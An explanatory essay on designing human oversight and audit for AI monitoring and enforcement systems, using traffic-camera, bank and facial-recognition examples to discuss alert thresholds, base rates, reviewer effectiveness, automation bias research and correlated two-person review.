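# Human oversight and audit in AI monitoring and enforcement systems: how to design them, and when

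## How AI monitoring systems work and where people come in

An AI monitoring system uses a model to watch people, organisations or other AI systems and raise alerts that can lead to action against them. Road agencies use such systems to find drivers using their phones, banks to find suspicious payments, benefit offices to find claims that look fraudulent, and AI companies to find accounts that break their rules. The body that runs the system is the operator. An enforcement action is anything the operator or a partner agency does to someone because of an alert, such as a stop, a fine, a suspended account or a report to the police. Human oversight means that people watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Audit is the later examination of what the system and its users did.

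Most of these systems follow the same sequence, whatever they monitor. A sensor or data feed supplies material, a model scores each item, and scores past a threshold raise an alert. A person may then check the alert. An enforcement action follows, the person affected may appeal, and there is, or should be, a record of the whole process.

Traffic cameras show the sequence clearly and are already common. The Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras* lists 19,583 offences in that Australian state in the first three months of 2026, including 6,781 for using a portable device while driving. A trial of a similar camera in England captured almost 19,000 images of alleged violations in two weeks, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* (2026).

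### One alert from end to end

In a hypothetical example, a camera sits on a gantry above a motorway. A state road agency runs it, a private vendor supplies the hardware and the model, and the police issue the fines. A driver passes underneath scratching her ear, with no phone in her hand.

The camera takes a photograph through the driver's windscreen, and the system stores it with the number plate, time and place. People have shaped her case before she arrives, because the agency chose the road and a technician set the camera's angle and exposure. Greek police who reviewed alerts from new AI cameras in spring 2026 found that dark clothing, reflections and scarves had produced false seatbelt alerts, To Vima reported. A technician can intervene at the photograph stage by moving a badly placed camera or switching it off.

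Next the model computes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the photograph resembles the pictures of phone use in its training data. Her photograph scores 0.81. This means an 81% chance that she is holding a phone only if the developers have compared the scores with known cases and adjusted them to match. Developers can intervene at this stage by testing the model on new photographs and retraining it where it does badly.

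The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the system raises an alert. The agency has chosen 0.7, so her photograph raises one. This is a false positive, an alert about someone who has not done what they were flagged for. A false negative is the opposite error, when a driver is holding a phone but the score falls below the threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more phone users. Suppose that 100,000 drivers pass in a day and 1,000 of them are holding a phone. At 0.7 the system flags 950 of the phone users, along with 2% of the other 99,000 drivers, which is 1,980 people. About two in three alerts are then wrong, because drivers without a phone in hand far outnumber those with one. At 0.9 it flags only 99 drivers wrongly, or about one alert in eight, but it catches 700 phone users and misses 300. The woman scratching her ear would not have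 been flagged at 0.9, so whoever sets the threshold affects the outcome of her case without seeing it.

A low threshold can be a sensible choice if there are enough people to review what the model flags. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 2024 figures for the Australian state's phone and seatbelt cameras. The model made 208.4 million assessments and sent 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the vendor. The reviewers passed 137,000 to the state's revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines and later withdrew some of them. The vendor's staff therefore rejected about 95% of what the model flagged, and the revenue office dropped roughly one in six of the rest. The auditors regard the heavy review load as useful because it lets people check more of the model's output while its accuracy improves. However, the figures don't measure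 false negatives, because nobody in this process reviews the nearly 206 million assessments that the model filtered out.

In the invented camera example, a reviewer at the vendor opens the photograph to verify the alert, which means checking whether it is correct before anyone acts on it. The reviewer sees a raised hand and a dark shape, and confirms the alert. A police officer then looks at the photograph and agrees. Two stages of human review are normal practice in Australia. In South Australia, a human adjudicator verifies what the model has flagged and a trained police officer then validates it, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a state government page. In Queensland, two people at the revenue office look at each case after the vendor's reviewer has passed it on.

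The Greek figures show how much can depend on this step. To Vima reported that officers in one Athens-region traffic unit reviewed about 5,500 of some 13,000 recorded violations and confirmed only about 400. They rejected around 1,300 phone, seatbelt and similar alerts because the images did not support them. Across the system, officers found alerts for drivers who had only scratched their heads, for vaping devices that the software had mistaken for phones, and for an unbelted passenger when the car had no passenger. The remaining 3,800 or so were speeding cases. The cars may well have been speeding, but officers rejected these cases because the system had calculated average speed between two camera points, a method that officials argue has no clear legal basis. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the image shows what the alert alleges and whether the law allows a fine on that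 evidence. Police officials doubt that they can keep checking every image once hundreds of cameras are running.

After the second confirmation, the police look up the number plate. The car belongs to the driver's father, so the notice goes to him. Another error can occur here, because the plate doesn't show who was driving. South Australia makes the registered owner liable unless the owner names another driver. Since July 2026, an adult there pays A$592 plus a levy of A$108 and receives three demerit points. An officer can still intervene at this stage by declining to send the notice or by withdrawing it.

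The father can ask for a review, name his daughter as the driver, or go to court. If he only names her, the fine moves to the right person but the original error goes uncorrected. An appeal is the affected person's first chance to take part in the process, and they often bring facts that no photograph contains. Protothema's *More than 2,400 digital traffic fines issued through Greece's smart camera system* (2026) gave the first official figures for Greece's digital traffic system, which had issued 2,453 fines in about two months. Drivers objected to 420 of them and won 52 times. An officer had reviewed the recording in all 52 cases before the fine went out. Some of the successful drivers had a legal exemption from wearing a seatbelt or a health-related reason; others pointed to wrong times or unclear identification. These figures are little help in estimating how many people paid a wrong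 fine because objecting was too much trouble.

The record is the last part of the sequence, but the system has to write it at every step. A useful record for this alert would include the photograph, the score, the model version, the threshold in force that morning, the names of the two people who confirmed the alert, and how long each of them took. An auditor can use this record to review the decision. Without it, nobody could later establish whether the reviewers examined the photograph or clicked past it.

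### Two kinds of failure

The case of the woman on the motorway was an error, in which the model was wrong about her and the people meant to notice did not. Oversight also has to catch misuse, in which an authorised user uses the system for a purpose the operator never allowed. For example, an officer with a valid login might look up his former wife's number plate to see where she drove last week. This would wrong her even though the photographs are genuine and the model may have worked perfectly.

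A second reviewer can catch a misread photograph but not that search, because the search raises no alert for anyone to review. A log of searches might expose it, provided that the officer cannot edit the log and somebody else reads it. Operators can also limit what users see. In Queensland, software crops the images to obscure irrelevant details before the vendor's staff look at them. Such limits are needed because a photograph taken through a windscreen can also show passengers. The West Midlands trial, for example, produced pictures of a small child on a front-seat passenger's lap.

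The remedies for error and misuse can conflict. An extra reviewer may catch more false positives, but also has access to pictures of the insides of people's cars. Misuse can also cause errors. If a manager quietly lowers the threshold to bring in more fines, the resulting false positives look like the model's mistakes, and only a record of who changed the setting would reveal the manager's role.

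### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for organising the people who oversee an AI system. It came out of a 2025 seminar for computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. An officer who happens to glance at an alert on a colleague's screen would not meet this definition. According to the paper, oversight "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

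The framework has two main parts, a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, the people who work with it, and the rules and procedures around them. For the camera, these are detecting phone use, the model, the staff who handle its alerts, and the procedure for issuing a fine. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own task (here, preventing wrong fines and misuse), its own people and organisation, and often its own technology, such as a dashboard or a log. Overseers have to watch both the people and the model in the task layer, so the framework covers the officer's search as well as the misread photograph.

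Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what changed. A reviewer can complete this cycle in seconds, but an engineer may need weeks to notice that rejections from one gantry have doubled, trace the rise to low winter sun, take the camera out of service and see whether the rate falls.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, because those two people need different information and different powers. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the model, the task or the organisation so that future cases go better. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Applied to the invented camera, the scheme looks like this:

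| Point on the alert's path | Who can enter | What that person can do | Layer of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Technician | Move it, repair it or switch it off | Systemic |
| Score | Vendor's developers | Test and retrain the model | Systemic |
| Threshold | Road agency's manager | Raise or lower it | Systemic |
| Check of the alert | Vendor's reviewer | Reject the alert | Real-time |
| Fine | Police officer | Decline to issue it | Real-time |
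| Appeal | Reviewing official or court | Cancel the fine | No exact fit |
| Record | Compliance officer or auditor | Find breaches and press for changes | Compliance |

Appeals don't fit easily into Gaube and colleagues' three layers, because an appeal corrects a single output after the harm has begun, whereas real-time oversight acts before harm and systemic oversight looks to future cases. Gaube and colleagues allow for wider legal safeguards around the layers, and a right of appeal probably belongs there, but it is too important to an enforcement system to be treated as peripheral. Successful appeals are also some of the best evidence systemic overseers can get, since each one identifies a mistake that earlier checks missed.

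The arrangement works only if information passes between the layers. In Queensland, the transport department audits the model's results against human assessments every week and meets the vendor every quarter to review performance. The revenue office reports its reviewers' findings to the department, which passes them on to the vendor, so rejecting a photograph can help improve the model as well as spare a driver a fine.

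The framework describes roles, and one person may hold two of them. The camera's reviewer belongs to the task layer, as a worker who processes alerts, and to real-time oversight, as someone who can overrule the model. This is reasonable when the danger is a misread image. It doesn't protect against misuse, because a reviewer who copies pictures for private use is unlikely to report it, so someone else has to watch the reviewer. Adding people can also weaken a check. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The same could happen between the vendor's reviewer and the police officer. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The four trials suggest that it helps people find gaps in oversight on paper,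 but they did not measure whether using it reduces harm.

Overseers make the same two kinds of error as the model. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful cues from irrelevant ones. A reviewer who rejects every doubtful photograph will let some phone users go, while confirming them all will mean fining some people who were only touching their ears. Putting a person at each point in the table is therefore not enough, because how well they do depends on conditions such as adequate information and the power to act.

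Oversight can also be sorted by when it happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes design time, run time and inspection time. An agency chooses its first threshold at design time, its reviewers reject alerts at run time, and its auditors read the log at inspection time. Agencies do not always add safeguards in that order. Queensland was already using its cameras when it introduced its AI governance policy in September 2024. A year later, its transport department had human review and weekly audits in place but had still not done the full ethical risk assessment that the policy requires. An agency needs to decide which safeguards must exist on the first day that an alert can lead to action against someone, and which can wait until the system is running.

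## When a person's presence counts as oversight

A person can take part in an enforcement decision without overseeing it. A clerk who mails camera fines and an officer who signs two hundred of them at the end of a shift both take part, but neither is likely to stop a wrong one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call human oversight effective when it achieves its purpose, and they take its main purpose to be reducing risk. By that test, the officer's signature counts as effective oversight only if it makes wrong fines rarer or less harmful.

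The test can be more or less demanding. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails, from error detection, in which a person notices wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, in which person and model together do better than either would alone, is more demanding still. A reviewer of camera alerts has to be able to detect errors. Synergy would be welcome, but the reviewer can spare a driver a wrong fine without it.

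### Oversight, control and approval

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control and oversight more narrowly. Control means operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy, where people find failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid more. On these definitions, a reviewer who rejects a photograph exercises control, while an official who studies a month of rejections exercises oversight. Gaube and colleagues call both of them overseers, and laws that require human oversight usually refer to the reviewer.

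The narrower vocabulary guards against mistaking observation for prevention. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. Software that warns of a sudden rise in fines from one camera prevents nothing unless somebody can suspend the camera. They add that the line between oversight and control depends partly on how an operator draws the system's boundary. A factory with a human quality inspector can count as one system with a person inside it, or as an automatic line with an overseer at the end. Either description is acceptable if the operator states what the inspector is meant to achieve and how.

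Approval by signature can look like control from the outside. Manheim and Homewood describe processes that include a person as a formality, although nobody built the system to act on that person's judgement. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives some evidence of how this feels. In an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. An operator that collects such signatures can attach a name to each decision, but the people who sign may reasonably feel that they decided nothing.

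### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person has decided, as with Australian phone-camera fines. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or reverse it, as when a bank's software freezes accounts immediately and an analyst monitors the freezes and can lift each one. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in the individual case, though they may have set the system's limits beforehand and may review its record later.

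A person can fit one of these labels and still be unable to do anything useful. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was on the loop by design but had no time to respond.

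The same person can also make the real decision in some cases and merely stand by in others, which researchers call variable autonomy. Manheim and Homewood think this can work where the person can understand the situation and exercise judgement quickly enough.

Leaving people out is sometimes correct. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by setting strict limits in advance. This approach requires describing every relevant situation beforehand, which is rarely possible in enforcement. For example, some of the Greek drivers who overturned their seatbelt fines had a legal exemption or a health-related reason, which a photograph would not show.

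### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For the camera's reviewer, this means that rejecting an alert must stop the fine. If the back office ignores rejections, the reject button is what they call a pseudo-option.

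Epistemic access means that reviewers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to recognise that an alert may be wrong and know which action would help, but they do not need perfect knowledge.

An overseer with self-control can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion, intoxication or the work itself can take away this ability. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, so the lapse is due more to the job than to the worker.

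Finally, an overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control but use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that effective oversight consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a wrong fine is therefore not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed for it. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how much is enough in a given setting, so each operator has to set and defend its own threshold.

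Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into more practical questions. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible given its cost and the time available. These questions help locate a fault. For example, training will not help if the photograph never reaches the reviewer, and if it arrives too small to read, the operator should change the screen.

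### Three doubtful reviewers

Suppose a reviewer has eight seconds to check each phone-camera alert. She can reject any alert and wants to get them right, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a few seconds may be too little time to gain adequate knowledge. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes research on the effects of time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that they depend on the task. Eight seconds may be enough to see that a driver's hand is empty, but they are not enough to find out whether the law allows a fine for what the photograph shows.

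A fast pace also affects how people approach the work. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The pace of review depends mostly on the budget. At eight seconds each, the 2.7 million images that Queensland's vendor reviewed in 2024 would take 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time staff. At thirty seconds each, they would take 22,500 hours and about thirteen staff. Whoever sets the budget therefore limits how much reviewers can learn about each image, and should find out what they miss at that pace before relying on them.

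A second reviewer has plenty of time and may reject any alert, but his manager counts rejections against him. His power is real, since a rejection cancels the fine, and Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive. The problem is his intentions, because the penalty sets his own interests against the driver's. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, he has the authority to act but perhaps not the willingness.

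The penalty can be informal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may let a doubtful output stand if overriding it means filing a report. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that, where managers measure throughput, overriding should not harm an overseer's career. The more the penalty influences the second reviewer, the less effective he is as an overseer, and the operator can correct this without changing the model.

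A third reviewer fails on epistemic access because she sees only the model's score. She has time, authority and good intentions, but she cannot tell from a score of 0.81 whether the driver was holding a phone or scratching an ear. She can only agree with the model or apply a stricter threshold of her own, which software could do more cheaply.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing overseers the model's confidence, the factors behind its output and its known limits when they decide. This would help an overseer somewhat, but it is information about the model, and she needs the photograph to check the alert. Even with the photograph, the score may influence her if she sees it first. Sterz and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which a high score draws attention to evidence that fits it.

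### Green's argument

All three reviewers would satisfy a rule that merely required a human decision. The legal scholar Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and concluded that this problem runs through the whole approach. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person makes or can override the final decision.
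2. This condition protects people only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection.
5. Officials and the public nevertheless treat it as protection, so agencies adopt flawed systems that would otherwise face closer scrutiny.
6. When such a system does harm, the blame falls on the person nearest the decision instead of the leaders and vendors who designed the arrangement.

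For the third step, Green cites cases of people trusting algorithms too much and of people overriding them badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden risk assessment tools, frequently to detain people the tools recommended releasing. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem. None of the policies defines the word, and the explanations that many of them call for can increase people's trust in wrong outputs.

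Green illustrates the fifth step with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing if they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a tool that is not allowed to change any has no use.

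The sixth step is based on a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. Yet the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions help explain the problem with blaming only the officers, who can share responsibility for a careless investigation but had no power over the choice of system.

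### Experiments on automation bias

Green's third step is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it many times since. Most of them study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict way to measure errors of commission, by counting how often a wrong output makes someone abandon a correct judgement.

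Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a similar measure in *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and in most rounds could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

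Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and decision-making may partly explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could also have contributed.

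Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust the more common fault. That figure is doubtful because the 516 trials for the cadets roughly match the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The rejections therefore appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

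A larger experiment shows which errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Participants corrected 82% of spelling mistakes such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. They averaged 48 seconds on each of the later tables, so haste is unlikely to explain the result.

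Beck and colleagues also randomly varied the conditions of the work. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra task led them to reject fewer figures. Accuracy hardly changed, at 66% and 68% in the two groups, because those who rejected fewer figures also rejected fewer correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The experiment offers some support for the worry about the penalised reviewer, although having to supply a figure is a much milder deterrent than a manager's disapproval.

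Professionals in a more realistic setting behaved differently. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

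The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report finding no automation bias. The generic AI still influenced their decisions. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

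These results weaken the hope that overseers will correct a discriminatory system, because even a weak influence on each choice changed the overall pattern. Interviews with 13 participants suggest this happened partly because they saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

Earlier medical research found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. The readers could see the mammograms throughout,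 so access to the evidence is not enough when it is hard to interpret. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no detectable sign that doctors had adopted an AI's assessments as their own. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the AI's help from the notes of those who did not. But the trial looked for changes in what doctors wrote, and doctors who don't copy the AI may still miss its mistakes.

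The evidence supports a weaker version of Green's third step. People often miss a model's errors, but the rate ranges from under a tenth to well over half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An operator therefore cannot assume either that its reviewers will catch errors or that they will miss them.

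### Replies to Green

Some oversight tasks are much easier than those Green emphasises. A judge with a risk score has to assess a prediction about the next two years, which nobody can check on the day of sentencing, whereas someone reviewing a phone-detection camera's flags has a photograph of the alleged offence. Queensland's reviewers rejected most of what the model flagged, so they do not seem to have deferred to it, although they let some mistakes through. Green himself mentions that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

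Whether human review appears to work also depends on how success is measured. *READY or Not* (2026) cautions against easy confidence in human review, citing Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An overseer can fail that test of synergy and still reduce harm, because overall accuracy gives every error the same weight, even though some do more harm than others.

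In the invented motorway camera example, the model at the stricter threshold flagged 700 phone users and 99 innocent drivers and missed 300 phone users, making 399 errors. Suppose a cautious reviewer then rejects 80 of the 99 false alerts, but also 100 of the 700 true ones. Wrong fines fall from 99 to 19, but total errors rise to 419, so the reviewer and model together are less accurate than the model alone. The operator has to decide how much worse it is to fine an innocent driver than to miss a guilty one before it can say whether oversight works.

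Better interfaces may also help people do what Green doubts they can. Green partly accepts this, and names designs that make people form a preliminary judgement before they see the model's output. Sterz and colleagues describe another method, in which the model proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. In some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer, a counterexample to the view that explanations do not help.

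Other designs have avoided harm but helped little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on 122 difficult items, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers improved their accuracy where the model was right, but not meaningfully where it was wrong. Giving them smaller subtasks, without the model's answers, left their accuracy about the same as without help. An interface therefore needs to be tested on cases the model gets wrong, because those are the cases the overseer is there for.

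Green proposes institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using it in writing and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Green would rely on people alone where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mainly on the algorithm where the reverse is true. In cases between these, he would combine the two only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre study, similarly calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system of technical, organisational and policy measures.

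Institutional review can address problems that reviewers of individual cases cannot. Green argues that even perfect overseers would not justify a system that violates rights when it works as intended, and that their presence might make the system harder to oppose. A reviewer who confirms only genuine matches does not answer the objection that police should not scan a crowd's faces at all. However, public approval is harder to arrange for a bank or an AI company, which may close someone's account without answering to voters. Public approval also applies to the system as a whole, so it cannot correct errors in individual cases, such as flagging a driver who was scratching her ear.

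For that reason, institutional oversight is better understood as a condition on individual oversight than as a replacement for it. Green defines human oversight only as judgement at the moment of a decision, and he does not propose to abolish it. His dispute with its defenders is largely about who has to prove what. *READY or Not* proposes meeting his demand by measuring the success rate of human review or, failing that, stating it openly as an assumption. A road agency would then have to show, before issuing its first fine, how many false alerts its reviewers catch at the pace they will actually work. If a wrong fine later got through, the same figures would help show whether a reviewer had been careless or the agency had given its reviewers a task they could not do.

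## Checking an alert before acting on it

An agency has to know how many false alerts its reviewers will face before it can say how many they catch. The number of false alerts depends partly on the quality of the model, but often more on how rare targets are among the people scanned. When very few are targets, even an accurate model is wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Why most alerts about rare targets are false

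Suppose a system compares 1,000,000 travellers with a list of wanted people, and 100 of the travellers are on it. It detects 90% of them, so it raises 90 correct alerts. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 travellers who are not on the list. Only 90 of the 1,090 or so alerts are correct, which is about one in twelve.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

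Here b is the base rate (the share of people scanned who are targets), d is the detection rate, and f is the false positive rate. With b at 0.0001, d at 0.9 and f at 0.001, the share of alerts that are correct is about 0.083. If 10,000 of the million travellers were wanted instead of 100, the same model would raise 9,000 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so about nine in ten would be correct. A vendor that tests its model on a collection full of targets can therefore report a higher success rate than the operator will see in use.

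For half the alerts to be correct at the original base rate, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, an eleventh of its former level. A higher threshold would help but would also miss more wanted people, so the usual alternative is to have human reviewers remove the false alerts.

### One reviewer, then two

Suppose one reviewer checks all 1,090 alerts, rejecting 90% of the false ones and confirming 90% of the correct ones. About 100 false alerts and 81 correct ones remain. The reviewer has spared 900 people a wrongful stop and let 9 wanted people go. If the police act on all the remaining alerts, more than half of the stops will still be mistakes.

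A 90% catch rate is also optimistic. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate for the hardest errors was only 31%. A reviewer who caught false alerts at that rate would miss 690 of them.

Adding a second reviewer of equal skill, and stopping someone only if both reviewers confirm the alert, would leave 10 false alerts and 73 correct ones if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Nearly nine in ten stops would then be justified, but the model and the two reviewers together would miss 27 of the 100 wanted people. Missing that many may be acceptable if it avoids wrongful arrests, but perhaps not if an alert only leads an officer to look at a passport again.

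The two reviewers' mistakes are usually related, because some false alerts are harder to recognise than others. For example, 800 of the 1,000 false alerts might concern travellers whose names merely resemble a wanted person's, while the other 200 concern travellers who share both a name and a date of birth with one. A reviewer who confirms 2.5% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones lets through 20 and 80, or 100 in all, as before. A second reviewer with the same rates, working separately, then lets through about 33 instead of 10, because most of the alerts that passed the first check are hard for anyone looking at the same evidence.

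Shared information increases the overlap. If both reviewers see a score of 0.97 before they read the traveller's details, it can anchor both their judgements. Knowing that a colleague has accepted the alert can have the same effect, and it adds social pressure, since rejecting the alert means contradicting that colleague. A second reviewer who always agrees with the first removes no further false alerts.

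A simple formula shows how much this matters:

share of false alerts that both confirm = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

In this formula q is the chance that either reviewer confirms a false alert, here 0.1, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both people always make the same ones. The example with easy and hard cases works out at an r of 0.25. The same formula gives the share of correct alerts that both confirm if q is set to 0.9. Assuming the same r for both kinds of alert, the results are:

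| Correlation between reviewers' mistakes (r) | False alerts both confirm | Correct alerts both confirm | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 73 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 75 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 77 | 58% |
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 45% |

Even at 0.5, the second reviewer prevents 45 wrongful stops, but an operator that assumed the reviewers were independent would expect 10 wrongful stops and get 55. A rule that requires two people, such as the one in the EU's AI Act for some biometric matches, therefore gives much less protection if both look at the same screen.

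Giving the second reviewer different evidence is probably the best way to reduce the overlap. Two people who compare the same name and date of birth will tend to confirm the same wrong traveller, whereas one person who looks up the passport number may be able to establish whether the match is correct. If there is no further evidence, the operator can at least hide the score and the first reviewer's verdict until the second reviewer has decided.

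### Blind, sequential and sampled review

In blind review, two people judge every alert without knowing each other's decisions. In the example, this takes 2,180 checks. In sequential review, the second person sees only the alerts that the first has confirmed, which takes 1,271 checks. At two minutes per check, sequential review saves about 30 hours of work.

Sending only confirmed alerts to the second reviewer reveals the first verdict, even if that verdict is hidden. An operator can mix in some alerts that the first reviewer rejected, so that the second reviewer can't guess the verdict from the queue. Adding 181 rejected alerts to the 181 confirmed ones brings the total to 1,452 checks, still a third fewer than full blind review.

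The mixture also gives a little information about wanted people whom the first reviewer wrongly let go. There are 9 of them among the 909 rejected alerts, so a sample of 181 would contain about two.

Another advantage of blind review is that it records disagreements. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 196 alerts, of which 16 are correct, and a third person can look at those 196 more closely. However, a low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret, because it could mean that both reviewers are excellent or that both make the same mistakes.

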